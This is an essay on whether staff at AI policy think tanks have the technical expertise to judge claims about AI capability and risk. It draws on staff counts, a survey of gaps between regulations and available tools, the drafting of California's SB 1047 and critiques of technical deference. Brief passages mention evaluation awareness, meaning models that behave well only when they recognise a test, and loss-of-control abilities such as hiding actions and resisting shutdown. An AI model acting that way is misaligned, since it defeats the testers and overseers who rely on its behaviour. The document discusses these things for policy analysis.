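# Technical expertise in AI policy organisations, and whether non-technical staff can assess claims about AI risk

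## What AI policy organisations do and who works in them

AI policy organisations are think tanks, university centres and advocacy groups outside government that study rules for artificial intelligence or campaign for them. Their staff write reports, brief legislators, testify at hearings and suggest wording for bills. Much of this work depends on capability claims and risk claims. A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, and it usually rests on a test or demonstration. A risk claim is a statement that AI could cause a particular harm, and it combines a capability claim with assumptions about people, institutions and the future. Many of the people who pass these claims on to governments studied law, economics, politics or philosophy and have never built or tested an AI system. Critics think this makes their advice unreliable. Others think it matters little, or that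 an adviser's independence matters more.

Suppose a legislator wants an aide's opinion on a policy brief within two days. Its author cites a technical paper to warn that a new AI model can break into hospital computer networks, and recommends a law requiring companies to test such models before release. The aide has a history degree and the author has a law degree. Neither has the practice networks, the model without its safeguards, or the skill needed to repeat the paper's test. How much should the aide believe, and does it matter that the author could not have run the test either?

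Aides in a similar position are common in Washington. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that staff keep coming to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. Legislators in 48 states had also introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the time that article appeared.

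Congressional staff can ask colleagues and Congress's own research services for help. A Belfer Center report on scientific advice to Congress also lists sources outside Congress, including executive agencies, think tanks, universities, non-profits, lobbyists and the National Academies. Staff also ask chatbots. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Axios, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, in which 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic. That share was up from 17% a year earlier and was about the same as the shares for experts and web searches. Staff who ask a chatbot to check a brief about chatbots still have to judge whether its answer is right. Wilson (2026), who trains staff on Capitol Hill, testified to a House committee that they feel behind on AI, but that complaint was about using AI tools, which is a different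 skill from judging claims about them.

### The organisations, and how a claim travels through them

The closest thing to a census of American AI policy organisations is several years old. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson et al., 2021) tracked 42 organisations that published AI policy papers in or near the United States. It classed 27 as think tanks, policy institutes or academia, 9 as civil society, and 6 as industry or consultancy. A blog post counted as a policy paper if it addressed a specific policy issue and gave policymakers clear recommendations.

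Some of these bodies are general think tanks that cover AI as one of dozens of subjects, such as the Brookings Institution and RAND, which began in the 1940s as a research group for the US Air Force. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* is typical of much AI policy writing. It covers how the AI efforts of governments and international bodies fit together, and a reader can dispute its arguments without knowing any machine learning.

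Others specialise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies how AI and other new technologies affect national security. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford in 2018 under Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics. Its researchers have since published in *International Organization*, a politics journal, and at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works on the most advanced models, the chips that run them and competition with China, according to its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*.

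The AI Now Institute is closer to campaigning, and its staff write about commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group. The Foundation for American Innovation does research and runs events, while a separate legal entity, FAI Action, handles lobbying, according to the foundation's *About* page. The foundation also trains mid-career conservative staff in AI policy. Other such programmes include the Horizon Fellowship, which places people who know emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Epoch AI's researchers, by contrast, mostly gather data on trends in AI and leave recommendations to others.

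A claim usually passes through several documents before it reaches legislation. Researchers at a company, a university or a government institute run an experiment and write a paper that gives the number of trials, the help the model had and the conditions in which it failed. A policy analyst reads the paper, writes a brief and meets congressional staff, perhaps for half an hour. One of the staff then drafts a clause for a bill. Each step leaves less room for detail, and the conditions of the experiment are easy to cut.

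According to its annual report (CSET, 2023), CSET had 63 full-time staff, published more than 50 reports that year, gave more than 300 briefings, or roughly six for every report, and testified eight times. One briefing, in March 2023, presented work on the misuse of language models for disinformation to the White House science office. The centre also says its early research on semiconductor supply chains laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. This is CSET's own account of its influence, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

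Sometimes the person who explains a technical finding to policymakers can also read the original papers as a researcher would, but more often those are different people. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* includes an example of someone who could do both, Steven Veld, a student of computer science and mathematics with a background in machine-learning research. During his fellowship he prepared a briefing for congressional staff on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise a test as a test. (If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good result is much weaker evidence of how it will behave otherwise.) He also drafted recommended revisions to the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill.

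### Three meanings of "technical"

People who argue over whether a think tank employs enough technical staff often mean different things by the word.

The easiest meaning of "technical" to check is a degree, but the subject of the degree matters. Will Taylor, a research manager at GovAI, studied physics and chemistry. Sven Herrmann, another of the IAPS fellows, has a doctorate in mathematics. Both would count as technical in most government offices and could presumably follow the statistics in a machine-learning paper, but a chemistry course doesn't teach how to train a language model or what commonly goes wrong in testing one.

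Hands-on experience does not always come with a matching degree. Zoe Williams, who has co-directed IAPS, has a bachelor's degree in statistics and psychology, but she earlier headed a research and development effort in language technology with 13 teams on four continents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Zoe Williams*. A rule based only on computer science degrees would exclude her. Most critics are referring to hands-on experience, so from here on "technical staff" means people who have built, trained or experimentally tested AI systems, or who do so in their present job. Everyone else, including the physicist, is non-technical staff.

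Another kind of expertise is the ability to check a result, which means finding the original paper, seeing what the researchers compared with what, noticing that the model had hints, and working out whether the headline follows. No degree certifies this ability. Some statisticians, science journalists and patent lawyers do a version of this work for a living, and some engineers are bad at it outside their own field. Jam Kraprayoon, a senior researcher at IAPS, works on AI agents and advanced cyber capabilities, and Lawfare's *Jam Kraprayoon* lists his degrees as politics and government. Those degrees are not evidence either way about whether he can critically assess a benchmark paper. For the aide on Monday morning, this is the ability that matters in the brief's author, and it is the hardest of the three to see from outside.

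### Four kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on what the author claims. The hospital brief contains four separate claims, even if its author combined them in one sentence.

One is about **what a test measured**. If the model broke into thirty of fifty practice networks, a reader would want to know, before relying on that result, whether the practice networks resembled real ones, whether solutions to the exercises were in the model's training data, how many attempts the model had at each network, and whether a person steered it when it got stuck. Knowledge of machine learning matters most here, but even here it is not enough, because somebody also has to know how real networks are defended, which is a separate specialty.

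The brief also makes a claim about how harm would follow. Criminals would have to get hold of the model, choose hospitals over other targets, avoid notice long enough to do damage and find a way to profit. People who study ransomware gangs know about this, and so do people who run hospital IT departments on small budgets. A machine-learning researcher can say whether the safeguards on the public version are likely to hold, which is one step, but has no special authority on the others and may not realise this.

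If the author adds that next year's models will manage the whole attack without human help, that is a claim about **what future systems will do**. It depends on computing power, training methods and data, so knowledge of machine learning should be relevant. Researchers have tested whether such knowledge improves people's forecasts using the LEAP panel, a recurring survey in which technical and policy experts forecast the same events.

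Finally, the recommendation rests on a claim about what a rule would achieve. Lawyers, economists and former officials are the people to ask whether companies would comply, whether the agency could hire inspectors, and whether the courts would uphold their decisions. But a rule may depend on a technical tool that nobody has built. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from public bodies in the European Union, the United States and China and found significant gaps between what the documents ask for and what existing technical tools can do. A law requiring proof that a model has no dangerous hidden abilities would run into this problem, because it is much easier to show through testing that an ability is present than that it is absent.

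The missing knowledge may also be outside machine learning. IAPS staff, for example, work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips that would help enforce export controls. A think tank would need to ask a chip designer whether a determined smuggler could defeat such a feature, because even excellent machine-learning engineers on its staff might not know.

Assessing claims about test results nearly always requires machine-learning knowledge. Claims about future systems and about the effect of rules require some of it, depending on the case, and claims about how harm would follow mostly require other expertise. Zhang and colleagues found that the main topics of these organisations' output in 2019 and 2020 were innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation. Privacy, safety and security was mostly a secondary topic. This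 suggests that the organisations wrote more about institutions than about experiments. The output from those years predates ChatGPT, and the dangerous capabilities of particular models have since become a much larger part of the subject.

### Counting the people

Two people inside the field published headcounts in 2025. The broader count, from September, covers AI safety worldwide and gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

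The author searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then checked team pages, LinkedIn entries and publications and made what the author called an intuitive guess for each organisation. Part of the apparent growth comes from the method, because the newer list includes more organisations and the revised figures for past years are also higher. The data contain mistakes, such as a group that appears twice in the technical table, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. The non-technical table adds up to 489, but that includes the EU's AI Office, the British and American government institutes, and policy teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Without those five entries the total is about 380, which is probably the better figure for AI policy organisations in the sense of bodies outside government, though it is still a rough estimate because it adds up the author's guesses.

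The narrower count, which covers AI governance in the United States, found 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. Its author sorted people by the job titles on websites and LinkedIn. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups in proportion. He left out government employees, most professors, anyone in technical alignment research, and people who would leave decisions about AI entirely to companies. He has kept the list of names private, offering to share it case by case, so readers cannot check his sorting. They have some reason to check it, because he ran an advocacy group that had trouble raising money and he was arguing that the field should move people from research into advocacy.

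Both authors sorted people by the kind of work they do, and neither recorded anybody's training. People's work and training can differ widely, as at Epoch AI. The first author put 20 of its people in the non-technical table and the other 5 in the technical one, yet Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists 22 staff, six of whom have "engineer" in their job titles. The second author left Epoch AI out because its main business may not be governance research.

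Nobody appears to have published a count of the degrees or past jobs of AI policy staff. Staff pages allow a crude substitute, most simply a count of everyone whose job title contains "scientist" or "engineer". The 2026 pages of five organisations have enough detail for this count: Epoch, AI Now, GovAI, CSET (*Our Team*) and ARI (*Team*). The totals include operations staff and any fellows or advisers listed with the team, but exclude boards and separate lists of affiliates.

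| Organisation | People listed | "Scientist" or "engineer" in title |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 22 | 6 |
| AI Now Institute | 21 | 2 |
| CSET | 56 | 5 |
| ARI | 36 | 0 |
| GovAI | 60 | 0 |

The rule makes mistakes in both directions. GovAI's count of zero is close to meaningless, because most of its researchers have titles such as "research scholar" that don't indicate their training. Including the data research analysts and the two directors of data science would raise CSET's count from 5 to 11, but it is unclear whether all of them should be included. One of the analysts has a degree in computer science, according to CSET. CSET's *Catherine Aiken* records that one of the directors came to the centre as its survey specialist after teaching political science and research methods.

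Even people correctly identified as technical staff may not have the technical expertise that matters here. CSET's data scientists "gather, process and interpret data at scale", according to its *Who We Are*, and much of that data consists of documents about technology, many of them in foreign languages. This work is skilled, and some of it uses machine learning, but it is very different from testing whether a new model can break into a network.

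Biographies, where organisations publish them, are better evidence than job titles. ARI lists past jobs for its 36 people. Only one, a policy director, lists engineering and data science management, in biotech start-ups, while at least fifteen list jobs in Congress, federal departments or the armed forces. Of the 27 fellows in the IAPS class of 2025, three mention machine-learning research or engineering. Another four have a background in mathematics, physics, computer science or computational biology, and most of the others come from law, politics, economics or government service. People leave things out of short biographies, and fellows are not permanent staff, so these figures could be somewhat low, but only a large undercount would change the conclusion that people with hands-on experience are a small minority at ARI and in the IAPS class.

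Some of the people in charge also have non-technical backgrounds. Amba Kak, who co-directs AI Now, trained as a lawyer, according to her GBH biography. Samuel Hammond, whom congressional aides consult about AI, has degrees in economics, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026).

Several organisations make up for this by drawing on outside experts. CSET funds outside technical research through a grants programme. GovAI's affiliates include research scientists at Google DeepMind and the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. ARI's board of advisers includes the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Stuart Russell, but ARI says its advisers have no official authority over its decisions and that it does not necessarily agree with everything they think or support.

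## The case for more technical staff

The first argument for hiring more technical staff is that rules can depend on tests and tools that may not exist. Companies can only comply with a law requiring them to test their models for dangerous abilities if somebody has a reliable test. Similarly, a regulator required to keep track of who is training large models needs some way of finding out. People who cannot judge whether these tests and tools exist will sooner or later propose rules that nobody can carry out.

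Non-technical staff also depend on others for their technical facts. Whoever wrote the hospital brief could not have run the break-in experiment and had to trust those who did, perhaps a company that sells AI models or a group that campaigns against them. Stix argued in *Foundations for the Future* (2021) that a government body that cannot check technical claims for itself hands influence to outsiders. They can become its only source on what the technology can do, and can shape the rules to suit themselves. Outside experts are only a partial remedy, even for a think tank with a distinguished board of advisers, because staff have to know enough to ask them the right questions.

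### Rules that outrun the tools

The best evidence on unworkable rules comes from a survey that Reuel and colleagues presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They examined the EU's AI Act, two documents from the Biden White House, and two sets of Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other AI-generated content). The White House documents were the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles from 2022, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers identified requirements that depend on technical tools and compared them with published research on training data, computing power, models and outputs.

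Computing power is the simplest example. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). An honest company can count its own operations, but Reuel and colleagues found no way for a regulator to check whether somebody was training a large model without reporting it. They found only proposals, such as chips that limit or report the computations they perform.

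The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In 2024 nobody knew how to do this both comprehensively and reliably. Many risks had no evaluations at all, and researchers disagreed about whether the existing ones measured the right thing, so a company could have run every available test and complied with the law while telling the regulator very little.

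Executive Order 14110 called for standards for labelling and detecting AI-generated content. Researchers had made good progress on watermarks, hidden signals that a company builds into its model's output, but detecting content without a watermark was still difficult in every medium. So the tools worked better on content from people willing to label it than on forgeries.

Some of the gaps in the survey are only partly technical. The AI Act requires training data with "appropriate statistical properties" and attention to possible biases, but Reuel and colleagues note that there is no accepted definition of fairness to check this against. Legislators would have to choose a definition on non-technical grounds, and an engineer could then measure a model against whichever one they chose.

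The gaps have narrowed unevenly since 2024. More governments now have somewhere to run tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions, though almost no law specifies what should happen when one of these bodies finds a problem. The study did not measure whether the bodies have the specialist staff to do the work.

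Software can also check some of the AI Act's requirements. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes seven mismatches between the Act's Articles 8 to 15, which set the rules for high-risk systems, and the way generative AI works. It then turns the requirements into tests that a developer's software runs before each release. This is progress, but the paper deliberately covers mismatches that existing open-source tools could handle, so its success with those seven is little evidence about the rest. Even among the seven, anyone who writes a pass/fail test for the robustness of a system with open-ended outputs has to invent the pass mark. Little is known about how well such tools work in practice, because researchers have rarely tried them with real development teams, according to *Engaged AI Governance* (2026).

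The computing-power gap seems to have narrowed least. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still found that the main policies on chips and computing power assume controls that nobody has shown to be feasible.

Reuel and colleagues recommend that machine-learning researchers prioritise work that would close these gaps. They also recommend that researchers work more closely with policymakers, so that governments have the expertise to set priorities, turn them into specific requirements and enforce them. They cite a survey in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, compared with over 65% who went into industry. The survey dates from 2017, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how prepared governments are.

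They also give a warning from aviation. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX and classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny before two fatal crashes. The authors mention industry pressure and limited resources as other causes. Because the agency already had engineers, the example supports hiring people who understand the particular system, rather than just hiring engineers. A think tank that hires a machine-learning graduate to write about chip security could make the same mistake.

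This paper is hard to apply to AI policy organisations for two reasons. First, it is mostly about governments, which have to enforce rules, while a think tank only has to propose sensible ones, although the paper lists think tanks among the places where researchers could be useful. Second, a lack of tools is a different problem from a lack of staff. If every think tank in Washington had employed ten machine-learning engineers in 2024, there would still have been no way to detect a secret training run. But the engineers could have told their colleagues so before anyone drafted a rule that depended on detecting one.

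Legislators sometimes require technology that doesn't exist so that someone will build it. In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by 90% with technology they did not yet have. This is a respectable strategy, but drafters can only use it deliberately if someone has told them the technology is missing. Otherwise the law will have no sensible deadline and no fallback.

### Borrowed knowledge in Congress

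Congress has the same shortage. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models. Few congressional offices have anyone who could judge which of its requirements are feasible. "There's a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right," Samuel Hammond told Transformer. State legislators face the same difficulty with well over a thousand AI bills before them and usually fewer staff.

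Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and Transformer reports that briefings paid for by companies have taken over much of its role. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but earns its money selling them, so its advice on export rules has an obvious bias. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, says legislators need a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told". Spotting what a briefing left out is harder than following what it included, and probably takes more technical knowledge.

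This evidence is testimony from people who work with Congress, and none of them gives a count. Hammond's foundation trains technical staff, so he has some interest in the shortage being real. He is still very likely right, because few AI researchers go into government and companies can pay them much more.

The shortage's implications for think tanks are less clear. An aide who cannot evaluate a company's claim benefits from asking a think tank about it only if the think tank can evaluate it. Otherwise, the think tank just repeats the company's claim under a name that looks more neutral. That is the strongest reason for think tanks in particular to employ technical staff. However, congressional staff evidently find Hammond, an economist, worth consulting.

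### Warnings without a stated basis

Some critics accuse AI policy organisations of warning about catastrophe without showing why anyone should believe them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked in the Biden White House, asked in comments to Politico in October 2023 what the basis for these claims was, how likely they were to come true, and how certain anyone was about them. He was speaking about groups tied to one large donor, which had helped to place fellows in Congress.

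This criticism is unfair to the field as a whole. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk have written at great length on all of his questions, even if a reader may find their answers unconvincing. The criticism is fairer when applied to what reaches a legislator, which may be one page with the conclusion on it. Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, said in 2023 that advanced AI had him "freaked out". A year later he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and had become harder to persuade. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports him saying that being scared was not enough to legislate on, and that he wanted to hear which danger a law was supposed to prevent. A brief that named the model, the test and the steps from the test result to the harm would at least give him something to examine.

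A more careful version of the complaint appeared in December 2025 in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superhuman AI for many years. Kraus objects that the book's argument depends on unsettled questions. This is a better criticism than saying that the argument has no basis, because it directs attention to particular premises. He also recalls a post that Yudkowsky published on April Fool's Day in 2022, ostensibly as a joke, which called it "obvious" that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims. Advisers who treat an open question as obvious are of little use to a legislator, whether or not they have technical training.

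Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Yet he also said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same article gives estimates of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Part of the spread comes from differing definitions, since some people mean human extinction and others include the loss of human control over society. But these are all technical people, and they still disagree very widely. Hiring one of them would change how confident a think tank was in its estimate, but would not make the estimate better founded.

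Technical staff could still improve the discussion of claims that can be checked. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, and resisting attempts to shut them down. Researchers can test for each of these abilities, and someone with experience of such tests can tell a legislator whether an alarming result was a step towards one of them or a quirk of the experiment.

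Technical staff could also explain what researchers mean by their risk estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside an AI company can use "10%" to mean that they are deeply uncertain about a new technology, while the public hears it as it would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. An analyst who has spent time among researchers is more likely to notice the difference before putting the number in a brief.

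Technical authors can also write unworkable requirements. Venkatasubramanian helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, one of the documents in which a survey by Reuel and colleagues found gaps. The Blueprint says that people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems, but the survey found no robust way to establish whether a model is harmless. This was not a serious failing in the Blueprint, which only set out principles, but bills have to be more exact.

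### A drafting example: SB 1047

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against disasters such as mass-casualty weapon attacks or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

The bill applied only to "covered models". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March draft defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as such a model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion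 tokens, would therefore need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26-operation threshold.

Wiener's reasons for choosing a threshold of 10^26 operations were almost entirely technical. The average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computing power used to train them. The largest models up to then had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous abilities. He concluded that developers should begin testing for such abilities at the next size up. But he acknowledged that computing power predicts average performance better than performance on any individual task, and the bill was about individual tasks, such as helping someone to make a weapon. Judging how much this matters requires knowledge of machine learning. The choice of threshold also depends on how much cost to impose on developers for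 how much protection. President Biden's executive order also used 10^26, while the EU chose a threshold ten times lower.

Any such number also goes out of date, because developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations as training methods improve. A coalition of industry groups predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. The March draft dealt with this by also covering models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024". Fixing the year meant that a later, more efficient model of the same ability would still count. Without it, models would be compared with whatever 10^26 operations could produce at the time, and that standard would rise every year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted "in 2024" when it explained how the bill would keep up with progress, but noted elsewhere that the drafters had left the phrase in by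 mistake and would remove it. The committee also asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the benchmarks. A covered model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and from 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations. This moved the technical judgement from the legislature to an agency, which would have needed staff able to make it. The dollar figure rose with inflation, but the agency could not otherwise change it. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations eventually costs less than $100 million, and at that point the bill would no longer have covered a model that it covered in 2024.

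One technical-sounding objection to the March draft was wrong, and seeing why took careful reading but no knowledge of machine learning. The industry coalition argued that developers could not comply, because they had to declare a model safe before training it and could not know whether it was safe until they had trained it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could make such a declaration, and that if they couldn't, they could go ahead with safeguards.

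The most detailed technical criticism came from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-wrote an influential paper on training language models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he wrote that few if any of the people working on such bills had a background in AI, and that this one confused releasing a model with deploying it. A released model is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone builds it into a working system, so he wanted the law to regulate the systems.

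His best evidence concerned fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model to change its behaviour. Qwen 2, a Chinese model, answered that Taiwan had never been a country. After other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, it called Taiwan a sovereign state. Under Wiener's proposal, a model's original developer would stop being liable once someone else had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original computing power. The makers of Qwen 2 would therefore have remained responsible for behaviour they had tried to prevent.

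The final bill listed the kinds of modified copy for which a developer would remain responsible. One was a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out cheap fine-tuning, which Howard had shown to be effective. The wording may have been a mistake, since other clauses required developers to plan for every kind of modification. A lawyer could spot the odd wording, but would need to know how little fine-tuning costs to see why it mattered.

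Howard's argument that the bill would cover almost no large models was weaker. The bill defined an AI model as a system that infers how to produce outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", and he thought that a base model did not fit because it only predicts missing words. But he also said that training the base model takes more than 99% of the computing power, and a court would probably hesitate to read a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations as excluding the models that reach it. Howard (2024), in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, later traced the wording to a standard definition of AI that California legislators were writing into several bills and had assembled from definitions of AI *systems*. The March draft already had the same mismatch between models and systems before the committee inserted the standard wording. The final text defined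 "artificial intelligence" but not "model".

Experts also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Howard thought it was impossible to guarantee that a released model is safe, and unreasonable to ask its developer to do so, because anyone can cheaply fine-tune it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, thought released models carried a risk of irreversible harm and called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Hinton also supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford who was reportedly also founding a start-up, opposed it because she thought its shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models. Howard described the choice between control and open access as a question of values.

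The bill also had technical help. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organisation founded by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher known for widely used benchmarks. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. Anthropic suggested amendments, and the legislature adopted some of them. Few state bills get this much attention from people who build AI systems, so SB 1047 is a poor example of what happens when non-technical people write rules alone. Its known drafting faults were a definition borrowed from another context, two words left in by accident and a clause on fine-tuning that probably said the opposite of what its drafters meant. Catching them required both a line-by-line reading of the legal text and knowledge of how developers train and modify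 models, so technical expertise without close reading would not have been enough.

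## The case that technical training is overrated in policy work

Some people think governments rely too much on technical experts. One is Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist who was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, he argued that American officials had come to treat AI as a subject for engineers, although many of its effects would be on hospitals, jobs, schools and copyright, where engineers have no special authority. Researchers at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, reach a similar conclusion because they think much of the harm from AI depends on how institutions use it, which nobody can discover by testing the software alone. Some people who work in AI governance report that they seldom need engineering knowledge, or that the field mainly lacks people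 who understand politics.

### Who counts as a technologist

Mittelsteadt based his argument partly on counts of the members of official bodies. One count covered the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President. Only four of its 26 members had non-technical backgrounds, he wrote, and the other 22 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

The figure of four looks too low. The membership list in *National AI Advisory Committee*, a page on AI.gov, includes two law professors, a professor of social sciences, the director of a trade union federation's technology institute, the head of a software trade association, IBM's chief privacy officer and the executive director of Data & Society. All seven were serving when he wrote. One of the law professors, Daniel Ho, also has a courtesy appointment in computer science, but six remain without him.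 The group of 22 is also mixed, because an executive at an AI company may never have built anything. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for example, used to be a technology journalist.

The essay's opening example, the Senate hearing of May 2023, has the same problem. Mittelsteadt called the witnesses a trio of computer scientists, but Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and Christina Montgomery, the IBM privacy officer, is a lawyer. The third was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wanted the government to license powerful models. Before the end of the month, legislators in Pennsylvania had introduced a bill to study his idea. They would probably have paid attention to the head of OpenAI whatever he had studied. It is reasonable to worry about deference to the heads of AI companies, but hiring fewer engineers would do little to reduce it.

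The committee also heard from people other than technologists. In June 2023, two months before the essay appeared, it held briefings with civil rights groups, trade unions and an association of people with disabilities. The briefings don't show how much notice the members took, but they make it harder to infer the committee's blind spots from its membership.

### The National AI Research Resource

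Mittelsteadt's main example is the task force Congress set up to study a National AI Research Resource, a shared system that would give researchers and students computing power, data, software and support. Congress did this because many university researchers cannot afford the computing power needed to train and study large AI models. The law, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, required 12 members chosen from "technical experts in artificial intelligence or related subjects", with four each from government, universities and private organisations.

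Mittelsteadt thought the Task Force was the wrong group for the job. In his view, the underlying question was economic, namely whether the cost of computing keeps people outside the big technology companies from innovating. The Task Force instead answered an engineering question, how to build and run the resource. He found only two paragraphs in the 104-page report that established what the problem was. He also wrote that market research had found computing costs were not a major barrier to entry in most cases, so the plan might solve a problem that hardly existed.

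His count of paragraphs is fair. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposes spending $2.6 billion over six years and describes committees, security zones, a user portal and a timetable in detail. Apart from general statements in the summary, it argues that there is a problem mainly in two paragraphs of the introduction. One covers the race and sex of people who receive AI doctorates. The other reports that computing power and data have become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories. As evidence of the economic effect, it notes that private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell. But this might have happened because investors put larger sums into fewer, more established firms. An economist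 reviewing the draft would probably have asked for better evidence, such as a comparison of similar research groups with and without access to large computers.

The report had a real gap, but the members' training probably did not cause it. Congress told the Task Force to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of the resource and listed nine things its plan had to include, among them goals, a governance structure, security requirements and a way to fund it. The list did not include evidence of need. The word "advisability" left room for such evidence, and the Task Force did conclude that the resource was advisable. Still, Congress had mostly asked for a plan to build the resource, and a panel of economists would have had to cover most of the same topics.

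The report also lists an economist, Julia Lane of New York University, among the Task Force's members, whereas Mittelsteadt mentioned an economist only as auxiliary staff. Lane had earlier been a senior managing economist at the American Institutes for Research, according to NYU Wagner. From August 2022, one of the two co-chairs was a senior policy adviser. The White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021) called all 12 original members "leading technical experts", so the term was evidently broad enough to include Lane. Still, one economist among 12 is not many for a question about economics, and she may have been outnumbered.

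The market research is a weaker part of the argument. Mittelsteadt did not name it, and a barrier to entry keeps companies out of a market, but the NAIRR Task Force wanted the resource mainly for researchers, teachers and students. It would have admitted start-ups and small businesses only if they had won certain federal research grants. A start-up with investors can rent computers that a university laboratory cannot afford, so evidence about companies would not settle whether academics had enough computing power. Settling that would also take some technical knowledge, because an economist cannot estimate the shortage until somebody works out how much computing a given kind of research needs.

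Mittelsteadt did not conclude that the resource was a bad idea or that the Task Force had failed. His example is a good reason to ask any expert group to establish that a problem exists before designing a solution, and to include members who know how to do that. It is weak evidence that technologists were to blame for the omission, because Congress gave the instructions and few of its members have a technical background.

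### Harm that depends on how people use a system

*AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a 2024 Data & Society brief by Oduro and Kneese, argues that AI systems are "sociotechnical" because their effects depend on the people and institutions that use them as well as on their design. A system can pass every technical test and still do harm once a hospital, a police force or a landlord starts to rely on it. The brief takes its definition of sociotechnical research from the first annual report of the National AI Advisory Committee, which Mittelsteadt thought had too few non-technical members.

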